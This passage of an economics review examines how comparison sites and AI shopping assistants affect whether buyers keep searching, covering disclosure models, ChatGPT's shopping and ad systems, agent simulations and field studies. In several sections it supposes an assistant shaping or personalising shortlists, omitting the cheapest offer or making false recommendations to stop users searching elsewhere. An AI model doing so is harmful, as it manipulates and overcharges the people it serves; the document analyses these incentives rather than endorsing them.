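*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment closer to the restaurant problem. A sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas hardly any would have stayed silent if unravelling had worked. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Without repeated feedback,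 many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

So people who hide information can predict, at least roughly, that hiding it will work. A company that can vary its lists and record which buyers leave can test this much better than a player in a laboratory experiment can.

### Concealment from buyers who understand it

*Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (Boleslavsky and Krasteva, 2026) assumes that buyers have none of these failings, and finds that firms still conceal some information. In the model, firms compete through information instead of prices. For example, each producer on a streaming service decides how much a trailer reveals about whether a viewer will like the show. Selective consumers look at everything because they have no search cost, while casual consumers incur a search cost s for each firm they visit. Consumers don't know how revealing a firm's trailer is before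 watching it, but they correctly anticipate what firms will do.

A casual consumer stops at the first product that she expects to be worth at least r, where

s = ∫ (v − r) dG(v), taken from r to 1.

Here v is the value, from 0 to 1, that she expects from a product after seeing the firm's information, and G is the distribution of v across products. This is Rothschild's stopping rule with value in place of price.

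Suppose r is 0.5, and an informative trailer would leave half of the casual viewers expecting 0.4 and the other half 0.6. Only the second half would stop. If a vaguer trailer leaves them all expecting 0.5, they all stop. Their expectations are still correct on average, because a viewer who can't tell which half she is in should expect 0.5. But the firm may lose some selective viewers to a rival, because those who would have rated its show at 0.6 now rate it at 0.5.

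Firms would disclose everything if all consumers were selective, and nothing useful if all were casual, in which case each consumer would take the first product she found. Boleslavsky and Krasteva prove that when both groups are in the market, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, meaning one strategy that is best for each firm when all the others use it too. In that equilibrium, firms always blur the values around r.

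The blurring persists when more firms compete, and casual consumers can end up worse off. When there are few firms, they reveal some of the poor matches, and casual consumers who see one keep looking. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, a casual visitor who leaves is very unlikely to return, and only an excellent match will win over a selective visitor. Firms then conceal every value below r, so casual consumers always stop at the first firm they visit. They get the value of an average product minus the cost of one visit. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a visit costs 0.1, they can expect 0.4, compared with about 0.55 under full disclosure with many firms.

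Beyond the threshold, selective consumers, who compare everything, benefit from each additional firm because it leads to more disclosure of the best matches. They can also gain when searching becomes harder for casual consumers. If casual consumers' search cost is already high, firms need less blurring to stop them from searching further when it rises again. Selective consumers then get better information, although casual consumers bear the higher search cost.

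Boleslavsky and Krasteva's model is a counterexample to the general claim that concealment meant to stop a search can't work once buyers understand it. The model's casual consumers understand the concealment completely, and stopping is still their best choice. But the model doesn't show the belief effect, because a firm in it changes what a consumer thinks of its own product, and Boleslavsky and Krasteva assume that her expectations about the firms she hasn't visited stay the same. The model also has no intermediary and no prices.

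The effect also depends on what sellers know about the buyer. Board and Lu (2015), in *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets*, study sellers who offer the same products and can use tracking software to see what a visitor already believes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a book will suit her, and will buy it if the chance reaches 50%. The seller's most profitable sample raises her estimate to exactly 50% six times out of ten and otherwise shows her that the book is wrong for her. She therefore buys 60% of the time, although the book suits her only 30% of the time, and on average she gains nothing from buying. With a single product like this, every seller does the same in equilibrium, so she has no reason to visit another. If sellers can't see her beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which they tell her almost everything as search costs approach zero. But even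 when buyers can avoid tracking at very little cost, Board and Lu find no equilibrium in which they all do, because each benefits from the others' anonymity.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) also study selective disclosure based on personal data, and distinguish people who are wary of the data collection from people who are not. They find that requiring firms to ask for consent helps unwary people. It also helps when competition is weak or lopsided, or when firms can personalize prices. Otherwise, it can leave people worse off.

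### Which shoppers are exposed

Hiding prices can change a buyer's decision only when their search cost lies between what another visit seems worth after the full list and what it seems worth after the short one. In the seven-price example, that means a search cost between 44 and 59 cents. It makes no difference to people who enjoy browsing enough to continue after either list, or to people in such a hurry that they would stop after either. Of the buyers in between, those buying an unfamiliar product are the most vulnerable, because they have little besides the list to judge the market by and can't tell whether offers are missing. Knowing that the site leaves offers out protects some of them, but Enke's results suggest that many would need a reminder when they decide.

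Experience may not help much. Enke gave one group six practice rounds with feedback showing their own estimates, the correct answers and what they would have earned. Their neglect of the missing information was no lower in the following rounds. Jin and colleagues' finding was limited to people without repeated feedback, so learning may help more in their setting. People may find it easier to learn that withheld information tends to be bad than to work out what a set of missing numbers would have been.

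Shoppers get worse feedback than either group of participants. A buyer who visits another site and finds nothing cheaper knows that she wasted her time, but one who stops too early usually never finds out what the next site would have charged. If people learn from the errors they can see, shopping experience could teach them to stop sooner. To learn to search longer, a buyer would have to keep checking prices after deciding to buy, and she buys something like a printer only once every few years.

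## How do AI shopping assistants differ from the comparison sites in the study?

In the model by Hajaj and colleagues, the comparison site's one easy way to keep a buyer was to choose which prices she saw. An AI shopping assistant also chooses what she sees, but it can write the text around the options, remember what she has told it and answer when she asks for more. Some of these differences make hiding offers a worse way to stop her from searching, while others let the assistant stop her without hiding anything, mainly by changing how many new offers she expects to find elsewhere.

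### From a request to a shortlist

A comparison site lists the sellers of one product, whereas an assistant first has to work out which products might suit the user. According to OpenAI's help page on shopping, ChatGPT interprets the request together with context such as saved memories and standing instructions. It then draws on product data from merchants and other providers, and on responses the model generated before considering any new search results. A brand that the model already associates with quiet vacuum cleaners may therefore be more likely to appear when a user asks for one.

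The products ChatGPT can choose from depend partly on which shops it can read, and users have no easy way to check this. OpenAI reports that retailers such as Target, Best Buy and Wayfair have connected to ChatGPT's product discovery system, and that Shopify passes on data for the merchants that use its software. The shopping research tool also reads retailers' public pages, and OpenAI has an allowlisting process for merchants who want to be sure they can appear.

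ChatGPT picks products first, then merchants. When the user selects a product, she may see a list of merchants, which ChatGPT ranks by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the product. ChatGPT may also simplify product titles, summarize reviews and add labels such as "Budget-friendly".

The brands an AI shopping assistant recommends, and their order, may change when someone repeats a question. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls the result a "generated set" for this reason. A comparison site usually leaves out a price because of a rule that somebody wrote, whereas an assistant may leave out a product because of the search, the model's training, a misreading of the request or chance.

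### Who pays for the answer

Sellers paid the study's site for each sale it brought them. AI assistant companies earn money in more varied ways, and some of these change quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI said it accepted no payment for placing products in ChatGPT and earned no commission on purchases, TechSpot reported. Users who find a Shopify merchant through ChatGPT still pay in the merchant's own store, and OpenAI's help page on shopping mentions no commission.

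But ChatGPT now carries ads. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI (2026) announced a trial in February with logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. More than 100,000 advertisers now use them, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. They include Amazon's advertisers, who gained access through a September deal described in Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026).

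One system writes ChatGPT's answers and another selects the ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the ad system searches for ads that fit the conversation, and that a language model picks candidates. Auctions then place the ads, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). OpenAI says it always labels ads, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let advertising influence what ChatGPT recommends.

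OpenAI also sells subscriptions, and its more expensive plans have no ads. Google and Microsoft also show ads in their AI products, while the AI search company Perplexity has stopped showing them, according to the marketing guide *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Review Economy Just Became the Recommendation Economy* (2026) describes Google, Reddit and Yelp as competing to give shoppers recommendations and to get paid when those shoppers buy.

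Amazon sells its own goods and takes commissions from other merchants in its store. Guo and colleagues note that Amazon's Shop Direct service also lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. They add that outside offers can help consumers but can also divert purchases from the products on which a platform earns commission.

In *Recommendation Power* (2026), Franck and Peitz sort the motives behind recommendations into sixteen categories as part of an analysis of the EU's Digital Markets Act. The first category, independent advice, is the benchmark, and the other fifteen are objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it. Franck and Peitz write in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026) that a complete list of offers would make a poor benchmark because selecting and ordering options is part of the service. The table pairs the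 main sources of income with the closest categories.

| Source of income | Closest objective in the taxonomy | Does the company gain if the user stops searching? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on other merchants' sales | Third-party transaction monetization | Yes, if she buys through the assistant |
| Sales of its own goods | Own-offer monetization | Yes, if she buys one of them |
| Payment for a place among the recommendations | Sponsored recommendation | Yes, if she picks the sponsor's product |
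| Ads beside the answer | Advertising inventory generation | Often not, since further questions create room for more ads |
| Subscriptions | Engagement and retention | Not directly, since she pays the same whether or not she buys |

Only the first row matches the study. With ads beside the answer, the incentive can be reversed, because a user who is happy with the answer has little reason to click on an ad. The company then gains if she keeps looking within the assistant. Hajaj and Sarne's advertising-funded platform, which hid its most attractive seller, had a similar incentive. Keeping ads apart from answers makes it harder to act on this incentive but doesn't remove it.

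Another objective Franck and Peitz describe, "preserving the gateway", applies to every row. A user who finds a better answer at a rival may not come back, so even a company that earns nothing on the sale has some reason to discourage users from trying rivals. The belief effect could serve any of these objectives.

### Three products instead of thirty

People in the study searched more when they saw fewer prices, and assistants typically show only a few products. On that evidence alone, assistants should be bad at keeping users.

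When an AI shopping assistant shows a buyer only a few prices, her reason to look elsewhere depends on how she thinks they were chosen. Suppose she sees three prices for the same printer, and a comparison site would show her 18 new ones. If she takes the three for random draws from the market, there is an 86% chance that at least one new price is lower than all three, compared with 64% if she had seen ten prices. If she believes the three are the lowest of 60 that the assistant checked, the chance is only 18 in 78, or 23%.

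With an AI shopping assistant, a buyer's beliefs about which products it considered matter more than how many it shows. A comparison page with 30 prices is evidence that the site checked at least 30 sellers. Three products in a chat window could be the best of hundreds or the only three the assistant found, so the buyer has to guess or take the assistant's word for it.

### The impression of having searched everywhere

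An AI assistant that appears to have searched the whole web can change N, the number of new prices a buyer expects from the next site, which the study's site could not do. If the buyer thinks the assistant has already seen every offer, N is zero, and so is the critical cost. She then stops searching, however low her search cost is and whatever prices are on the list.

The number of new prices a buyer expects to find on the next site, N, can matter far more than which prices she is shown. In the seven-price example, a buyer who saw the full list and expected 18 new prices valued another visit at $8.00. Hiding the four most expensive offers reduced that value to $5.10. Showing her all seven prices but convincing her that the next site would add only one new price would reduce it to 59 cents.

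The impression may be correct. If an assistant has searched more widely, there is less left to find, and stopping is a good decision. But OpenAI warns on its help page that ChatGPT will not necessarily show all available products. The warning is general, so a user still can't tell how much of the market ChatGPT searched before giving a particular answer.

### More to compare than price

In the study, a buyer wanted one specific product at the lowest price. The site hid only offers she would never have chosen, so all she lost was the information they carried. Someone who asks an assistant for a vacuum cleaner may care about noise, weight and battery life as well as price. This makes hiding offers riskier for the assistant, because it can't predict for certain which one the buyer would have picked, and she may leave if nothing on the list suits her.

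But the buyer will also find it harder to notice that options are missing. She can easily compare the lowest prices on two sites, whereas the vacuum cleaners that two assistants recommend may differ in ten ways, so a worse shortlist is easier to overlook than a higher price.

Sellers also set prices in response to how an intermediary ranks them, whereas Hajaj and colleagues took prices as given. *The Limits of Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2026) models a platform that scores products on quality and price, where consumers learn how well each product suits them only by inspecting it. When the platform gives more weight to quality, consumers have more reason to keep searching because the next product is likely to be better. Sellers respond by lowering their prices or leaving them unchanged, so consumers can benefit from the ranking even if they buy the first product they see.

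### How an accurate shortlist can leave a buyer worse off

A shortlist also affects how a buyer weighs the products on it. In Guo and colleagues' model, product A has the highest quality, B is in the middle and C is the most basic. Without AI, a consumer sees only the two products that a platform hosts. An AI assistant can also find the third, and it shows her the two that are best for her, regardless of the platform's revenue. She then compares them herself.

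The buyer gives too little weight to either price or quality, whichever differs proportionally less between the two products, because the other stands out. Economists call this salience distortion.

Suppose A has twice the quality of C, and B is 20% better than C. Consumers vary in what they would pay for A, spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and they count quality at two-thirds of its true value when price stands out. The table shows what each product is truly worth to one consumer, and the prices at which no seller would gain by changing its own price. The prices are low because production costs nothing in the model.

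| Product | True worth to her | Price without AI | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $381 | $284 |
| B | $540 | Not on the platform | $34 |
| C | $450 | $95 | $14 |

Without AI, she sees A and C. A costs about four times as much as C but is worth only twice as much, so price stands out. To her, A seems worth $600 and C $300. After subtracting the prices, she seems to gain $219 from A and $205 from C, so she buys A. Her true gain is $519.

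The assistant calculates that she would now truly gain $616 from A, $506 from B and $436 from C, so it shows her A and B. A costs about eight times as much as B but is worth only 67% more, so price stands out again. A now seems to her to offer a gain of $316 and B $326, so she buys B. Her true gain is $506, $13 less than before, even though A is still on her list and is now $97 cheaper.

Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. Some consumers are worse off even though consumers as a group gain. When the platform hosts A and C, the assistant lowers the prices of both and raises total consumer surplus wherever the model has a stable set of prices.

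Consumers as a group can be worse off if the platform hosts A and B instead. B then appears beside A on some shortlists and beside C on others, but its seller must charge everyone the same price. The seller may stop competing for buyers who are also considering C and raise its price to earn more from the rest. A's seller then faces less competition from B and raises its price too. B still appears on the shortlists of people who no longer buy it, so showing more products doesn't guarantee more competition.

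If prices are held fixed, a buying agent that picks the best product avoids the paradox, because the consumer doesn't compare products. But sellers may charge more when they know that agents give quality its full weight. If the platform hosts A and B, the agent never makes both the platform and consumers as a group better off than without AI.

Buyers in this model cannot search further, so the model includes no effect on their beliefs. The harm comes from which product appears beside the best one, and an assistant with no commercial bias can cause this harm by accident.

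### An assistant can say which option is best

The buyer in the study had to draw her own conclusions from a list of prices, whereas an AI assistant can tell a buyer that a product is the best value on the market. If the buyer believes this, she doesn't need to estimate anything from the other offers, so it matters less which ones the assistant shows.

ChatGPT's labels come close to such a claim. According to OpenAI's help page, the model generates them from the information available to it, and they are not verified. A "Budget-friendly" label might mean that reviewers often mention good value, even if the product isn't the cheapest. A user who reads the label as a statement about the market could stop searching because of that misunderstanding, even if no offers were hidden. Users may soon hear from advertisers too. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of Sponsored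 Agents, which users can chat with after they click on a business's ad.

An assistant's claims can be false, which puts them outside selective disclosure, but users can also check them. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) shows that easier checking can make a recommender less honest. In the paper's model, a recommender favours one product for its own reasons and knows whether that product is better than a safe alternative. Each consumer can find out too, but doing so is harder for some than for others.

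If the recommender cannot commit to a policy in advance, making checking easier never leads to more false recommendations. If it can commit, easier checking can lead to more of them. People on the verge of checking will follow a recommendation without checking only if false ones are rare, while inattentive people will follow it anyway. When checking becomes easier, the recommender may profit more by giving up on the first group and misleading the second more often. This can happen when some consumers find checking very difficult, or when some are sophisticated and others naive, as is probably true of an assistant's users.

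### Knowing who is about to leave

A comparison site has no information about any particular buyer's search cost, so it has to show everyone the same short list, including people who would have found a longer one more convincing.

An assistant may learn how patient a user is from what she writes. Someone who needs a printer by tonight will probably stop searching after any reasonable answer, while someone who has been comparing printers for three weeks will probably keep looking. An assistant could save the shortlist that most discourages further searching for the people in between. This would strengthen the effect without hiding more offers, and an outsider who tested the assistant with a standard question might never see that shortlist.

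OpenAI describes a more helpful use of the same information. If a user has said she dislikes clowns, for example, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes when she asks for something funny for her dog. It may also focus more on price when she mentions a budget. A rule against using a buyer's circumstances would make the shortlists worse, because the assistant couldn't tailor them to her.

### Asking again instead of leaving

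In the study, a buyer who wanted more offers had to go to another site. A user of an assistant can type "anything cheaper?" and soon get a new answer, without giving a competitor a chance at the sale. The assistant's operator therefore has less reason than a comparison site to discourage her from seeking more offers, and mainly needs to keep her from seeking them elsewhere.

Follow-up questions can help with that. If three rounds of answers all contain printers at about $300, she may conclude that printers cost about $300. But all three answers may come from the same candidate set, which would make them much weaker evidence than quotes from three independent sites. An answer full of products she hasn't seen suggests that the first shortlist left out a lot, and may make her wonder what else is available.

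The effort of switching to another assistant depends on how much the user has told the first one. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* treats the effort of explaining what one wants as separate from the effort of looking through the options. A user who has made a one-line request can paste it into a rival assistant in seconds, while students in the comparison-site study needed a minute to find a price on PriceGrabber. After twenty messages about her kitchen, budget and allergies, starting again is much more work. Saved memories add to that work because a rival doesn't have them.

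### Leaving out the cheapest offer

In the study, the site always had to show its lowest price, which also protected the buyer because she could get the best offer the site had.

Assistants have no such rule. The price in ChatGPT's first answer typically comes from the first merchant in its ranking, and OpenAI says it may not be the lowest available. ChatGPT tries to point out the cheapest offer it has data on once the user opens the product's details, where a "Best price" label may appear. This order can have an innocent purpose, such as putting a reliable merchant first, but a user who relies on the first answer may overpay.

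Leaving out the cheapest offer doesn't necessarily make the buyer more likely to search, either. In the seven-price example, she valued another visit at 44 cents when she saw offers at $100, $110 and $120. If the site hides the $100 offer and shows her $110, $120 and $130, the lowest price is $10 higher, but so is the price she expects to find elsewhere. Another visit still seems worth 44 cents, so she is just as willing to stop as before, and pays $10 more.

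A comparison site that left out a better price would risk some visitors finding it on a second site. This risk is smaller for an assistant if fewer of its users check its answers elsewhere. It is smaller still for products that differ in many ways, because even users who check may not recognize the better offer.

### When an agent does the buying

A buying agent may show its user only the product it proposes to buy, or nothing until it has bought one. The agent decides when to stop searching, so the user's own estimate of the market matters much less. But the sites the agent visits could try to influence its estimates instead.

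An agent that calculates whether to keep searching would query another site unless the product were very cheap or its price hardly varied. The query would cost a few cents' worth of computing, and in the printer simulations another visit was worth more than a dollar after even the most discouraging lists. Such an agent might still be more susceptible than people to the Interval method, which discouraged simulated buyers but had no detectable effect on people.

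In practice, agents may stop for cruder reasons. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other AI agents represented businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want empanadas from a restaurant with free parking, and a purchase missing anything she had asked for was worth nothing to her. Her agent searched for businesses, asked them about prices and amenities, received proposals and paid for the one it chose.

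Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, however many there were. More choice also led to worse outcomes. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare (the total value customers received minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the list grew, but this did not improve its outcomes.

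The agents also tended to accept whichever proposal arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. If the proposals were equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first, but it couldn't have known they were equal without waiting for the others. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents settled for the first acceptable offer rather than really comparing offers.

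An agent that behaves like this doesn't estimate what the market offers, so a site can't distort that estimate by choosing which prices to show. A site could influence the agent far more easily by responding quickly or by controlling which few businesses it hears about. Limiting the choice of businesses can also help the customer. When the simulation gave agents the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome.

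All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents built on late-2026 models may search much more thoroughly. Newer tests mostly address other questions. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents shop in an online supermarket with two products in each of six categories. This can show whether page design influences their choice, but with so few products it can't show how long they would have kept looking. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) audits sellers' influence on AI shoppers, not the influence of whoever compiles the list.

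A company that runs a buying agent can build it to stop after two shops, so it doesn't need to change anyone's estimate of the market. If a user must approve the purchase, though, the company may still have to persuade her, and she can learn little from a single offer about what else is available. In the printer example, the buyer who saw only the $300 offer went elsewhere, while the one who saw all four offers stayed. The company might therefore get approval faster if the agent also showed her a few of the more expensive printers it rejected.

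## Do people who ask an AI assistant stop looking for better options?

A shopper who takes an assistant's shortlist for the best of the whole market has no reason to look further. If many people believe this, they should search less after reading an AI answer. The evidence is mixed. People click on fewer links when Google shows an AI summary, and households that start using ChatGPT eventually make fewer ordinary searches. But a study of online shoppers found no detectable fall in searching on the day an assistant made a recommendation, and some shoppers went on to compare products in the store. None of these researchers asked people what they thought they might be missing, so nobody knows how much of any drop in searching comes from this belief.

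### Fewer clicks on search results

The best evidence on clicks comes from a randomized experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews, the summaries that Google writes for some searches. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results if they could see the summary and 0.61 if they couldn't, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. (A later article by the same researchers in ProMarket puts the reduction at 39.8%.)

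With the summaries, people opened fewer pages per search, but they made just as many searches and clicked on sponsored links just as often. Most people also search for many things besides products. Someone can reasonably stop after reading one answer about how long to boil an egg, but a person buying a printer can rarely be sure that nobody sells it for less.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chat interface, for every search. Many people dropped out, and many others used different extensions to get around the restriction. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer links than the control group, but they may have been the people who liked chatting most.

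Browsing records show a similar pattern outside experiments. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their session after seeing a summary. However, the study counts a session as over once someone leaves the browser for five seconds, so a person who switched to a shopping app would count as having ended their session.

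### Fewer searches over time

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked American households' desktop computer use from October 2024 to July 2025. Users clicked through to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. These figures are hard to compare because people also use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a letter, which don't require visiting a website.

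Households that started using ChatGPT searched slightly more on Google, Bing and Yahoo at first. After 20 to 30 weeks, their weekly searches had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average, relative to households that started later. But households chose when to start, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time.

Shi and colleagues therefore also examined a change whose timing OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, the company opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Existing users who gained access used ChatGPT more, but their ordinary searches did not detectably change overall. Only households that had previously searched relatively little cut back, by 3.7 searches a week, or 36%. Search engines also appeared to send fewer people to brands' online shops, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

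Even a clear fall in Google searches wouldn't prove that people look at fewer options, because shoppers might be asking ChatGPT for alternatives instead.

### From the answer to the store

In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants to the same people's visits to twenty large online retailers. Their main results cover July to October 2026. They focus on cases where the assistant mentioned a store before the shopper did and the shopper had not visited it in the previous week.

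The day after an answer, visits to the product the assistant named reached 2.07 per 100 answers, up from 0.02 for the same people two, three and four weeks earlier. On 44% of the days when a shopper opened any product page at the store, she saw a product from her own answer. When Iannelli and Ai substituted a similar answer given to someone else, the share fell to 1.5%.

The assistant's answer therefore seems to strongly influence which product people go to see. Visiting a store doesn't mean they are still searching, because a shopper who has already decided may also have to go there to buy.

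Two other results are better evidence of whether people stop looking. Shoppers made about as many web searches as usual on the day of the answer (an estimated 3% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6% fall to an 11% rise). They also viewed two or more products in 31.4% of their store visits after an answer, compared with 26.2% of their other visits.

The finding on searches can't rule out a large fall in comparison shopping, because it covers searches on every subject. If one search in twenty concerned the purchase, all of those searches could disappear and the total would fall by only 5%. The comparison would also miss a gradual decline like the one Shi and colleagues found, because a regular user of assistants may already have been searching less three weeks earlier.

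The extra browsing was modest too. The share of visits in which people viewed at least two products that the answer had not named changed by only 0.1 percentage points. So the increase seems to come from people who looked at the recommended product and one other, or at several products from the same answer. These figures cover only browsing within the recommended store, not whether people also checked its competitors.

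After the assistant recommended a store or product, 89% of these shoppers' visits showed no sign of coming through its link, and many people typed the product's name into a search engine instead. Shi and colleagues' figure of 5.4% therefore probably leaves out many of the visits that ChatGPT prompts.

Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, a company with a commercial interest in how AI assistants present brands, and they keep the size of their panel confidential. However, they committed to their main analyses before retrieving the data from February to June, and found nearly the same match rates in those data, 42% and 1.2%. The study is also observational, so some people may have had the product in mind before they asked. But people were no more likely to have viewed the named products in the week before the answer than to have viewed other products in the week before an ordinary visit.

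### Searching by chat

Iannelli and Ai's shoppers chose when to ask an assistant, whereas Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, randomly assigned 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to different search tools. Participants looked for an event they would like to attend among roughly 4,000 Ticketmaster listings in New York City. One group used menus and a search box, another used an AI chat, and the third had both.

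Afterwards, each participant chose between a ticket to her event and various sums of money up to $50. One participant in twenty received what she had chosen in one randomly picked decision, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. The lowest sum she preferred to the ticket shows how much she valued the event.

| | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 156 | 102 |
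| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Average search time, in minutes | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Event categories searched, out of 3 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events displayed | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |

People who had only the chat searched longest and were least satisfied. They valued their events less than people who had both the chat and filters (p = 0.024), but the $2.96 gap between them and people who had only filters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.232).

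The effect varied greatly among participants. Among the 35% who said they had started with no particular event in mind, Allu and Kagan estimate that chat lowered the value of the chosen event by $15.89 compared with filters, and by $21.14 compared with having both. They found no significant difference for the others. These estimates are based on only about 127 people across the three groups. Participants also described their intentions after the search, so the tool they had used might have influenced their answers.

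Allu and Kagan offer two explanations for the poor results with chat. The first is that people ask only for what they already have in mind. The menus showed that the catalogue contained music, sports, and arts and theatre, but chat users had to guess what was in it. One person asked for food-related events, which the catalogue didn't have. On average, chat users looked at just over one of the three categories, although nobody was trying to hide the other two.

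The second explanation is that people get tired from writing requests, so they pick something near the top of the list. Chat users spent an estimated 37% of their session writing messages and waiting for replies, compared with less than 3% for people with filters. Chat users were also more likely to choose one of the first ten events. With either tool, people who chose one of the first ten valued their choice about $4.20 less than those who chose a later one.

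This pattern doesn't establish that chat users were tired. The filters listed events by date, while the chat listed them by how closely they matched the request, so chat users had a better reason to choose from the top. Allu and Kagan acknowledge that some may have stopped because the later results looked no better, which would be a sensible decision. According to search theory, a buyer should also stop sooner if each new request takes more effort, even if her beliefs about the remaining options haven't changed.

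The results did not depend on which of three OpenAI models the chat used, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4. But the models only worded the replies, and the same search system always chose the events. An assistant that suggested other categories or asked about the user's tastes might do better.

Allu and Kagan also cite an earlier experiment in which people compared products using either an AI tool or a search engine. The AI group made fewer queries and finished faster, whereas Allu and Kagan found that AI users took longer. People in the earlier experiment tended to accept the AI tool's answer when it was wrong.

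### How much people look at in practice

Outside experiments, people often combine chat with ordinary search. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, studied the assistant on Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. They grouped each user's visits into journeys, periods of activity that usually end with a booking or a long pause. In 42% of journeys that included a chat, the user never searched for a hotel. This figure may overstate how many people relied on the assistant alone, because many of their questions were about tourist attractions and some may not have needed a hotel.

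When a journey included both chat and hotel searches, 53% of users went back and forth between them. Their journeys contained about 150 hotel searches, compared with 21 to 24 when all the chats came before or after the searches. Yan and colleagues caution that a longer journey gives people more opportunities to switch. Still, these users kept looking after the assistant's first answer.

People looked at much less when researchers asked them to shop with an assistant. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, gave 40 people two shopping tasks each with Amazon's Rufus. On average, participants sent 1.9 messages and clicked on 1.2 recommended products per task, and rated their satisfaction with the chosen product at 4.5 out of 5. Some complained that they could see fewer options than in a manual search. Participants only had to put a product in the cart, so they had less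 reason to be careful than people spending their own money.

Sun and colleagues also had AI agents imitate each participant. The agents clicked on 1.9 recommended products per task, significantly more than the participants did. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated shoppers could overestimate how much real shoppers compare products.

A short conversation doesn't mean the user was happy with the answer. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of people shopping for clothes with conversational recommenders, most conversations ended within three turns. Conversations with a deliberately bad recommender ended slightly sooner.

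Surveys and news reports suggest that people often reject what assistants offer. Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggested. This rate is weak evidence of whether they kept looking, because someone who buys one product from a shortlist of three rejects two-thirds of the suggestions even if they look no further.

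In a survey of 2,000 British and American consumers, 69% of those who had received irrelevant suggestions from an AI assistant said they stopped using it and searched elsewhere (Tarre, 2026, *Shoppers embrace AI assistants but ditch poor advice*). Nosto, which sells product recommendation software to retailers, commissioned the survey, and people may not remember accurately what they did. But the result is plausible, and it fits the point that a poor shortlist can make buyers more hopeful about other sites. A poor shortlist may also simply make them trust the assistant less.

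### Good and bad reasons to stop

People may look at fewer products because they find a suitable one sooner. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. In one, the platform used AI to interpret the search queries of randomly selected shoppers. These shoppers viewed fewer products before they clicked or bought, and sales rose by 2 to 3%. Across the experiments, return rates and customer ratings did not get worse.

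This suggests that people found what they wanted with less effort. It doesn't show that they paid a good price, because a buyer who never learns of a cheaper offer has no reason to return the product.

Older recommendation systems also replaced some searching. In a field experiment on a retailer's website, shoppers used recommendations in place of the site's other search tools, and the recommendations helped them find lower prices and products that suited them better (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023, *How do recommendations help consumer search products*).

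Conversational assistants may have the opposite effect on spending. An experiment described in another ProMarket article found that people who rely on ChatGPT and similar tools for shopping advice tend to spend more without getting better products. They may have stopped before they found a cheaper option, or the assistant may have made the expensive ones sound more attractive. (Assistants that favour products because somebody pays for them raise further questions, which the next section takes up.)

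### What shoppers think they are missing

Suppose two people each buy the first printer an assistant recommends. One believes that no other shop sells it for less. The other expects to save $10 by checking three more shops, but would rather have the afternoon free. Their clicks, searches and purchases are identical, but only the first thinks there is nothing better to find. If the assistant's choice of offers led the first buyer to think so, its effect on her beliefs helped to stop her search.

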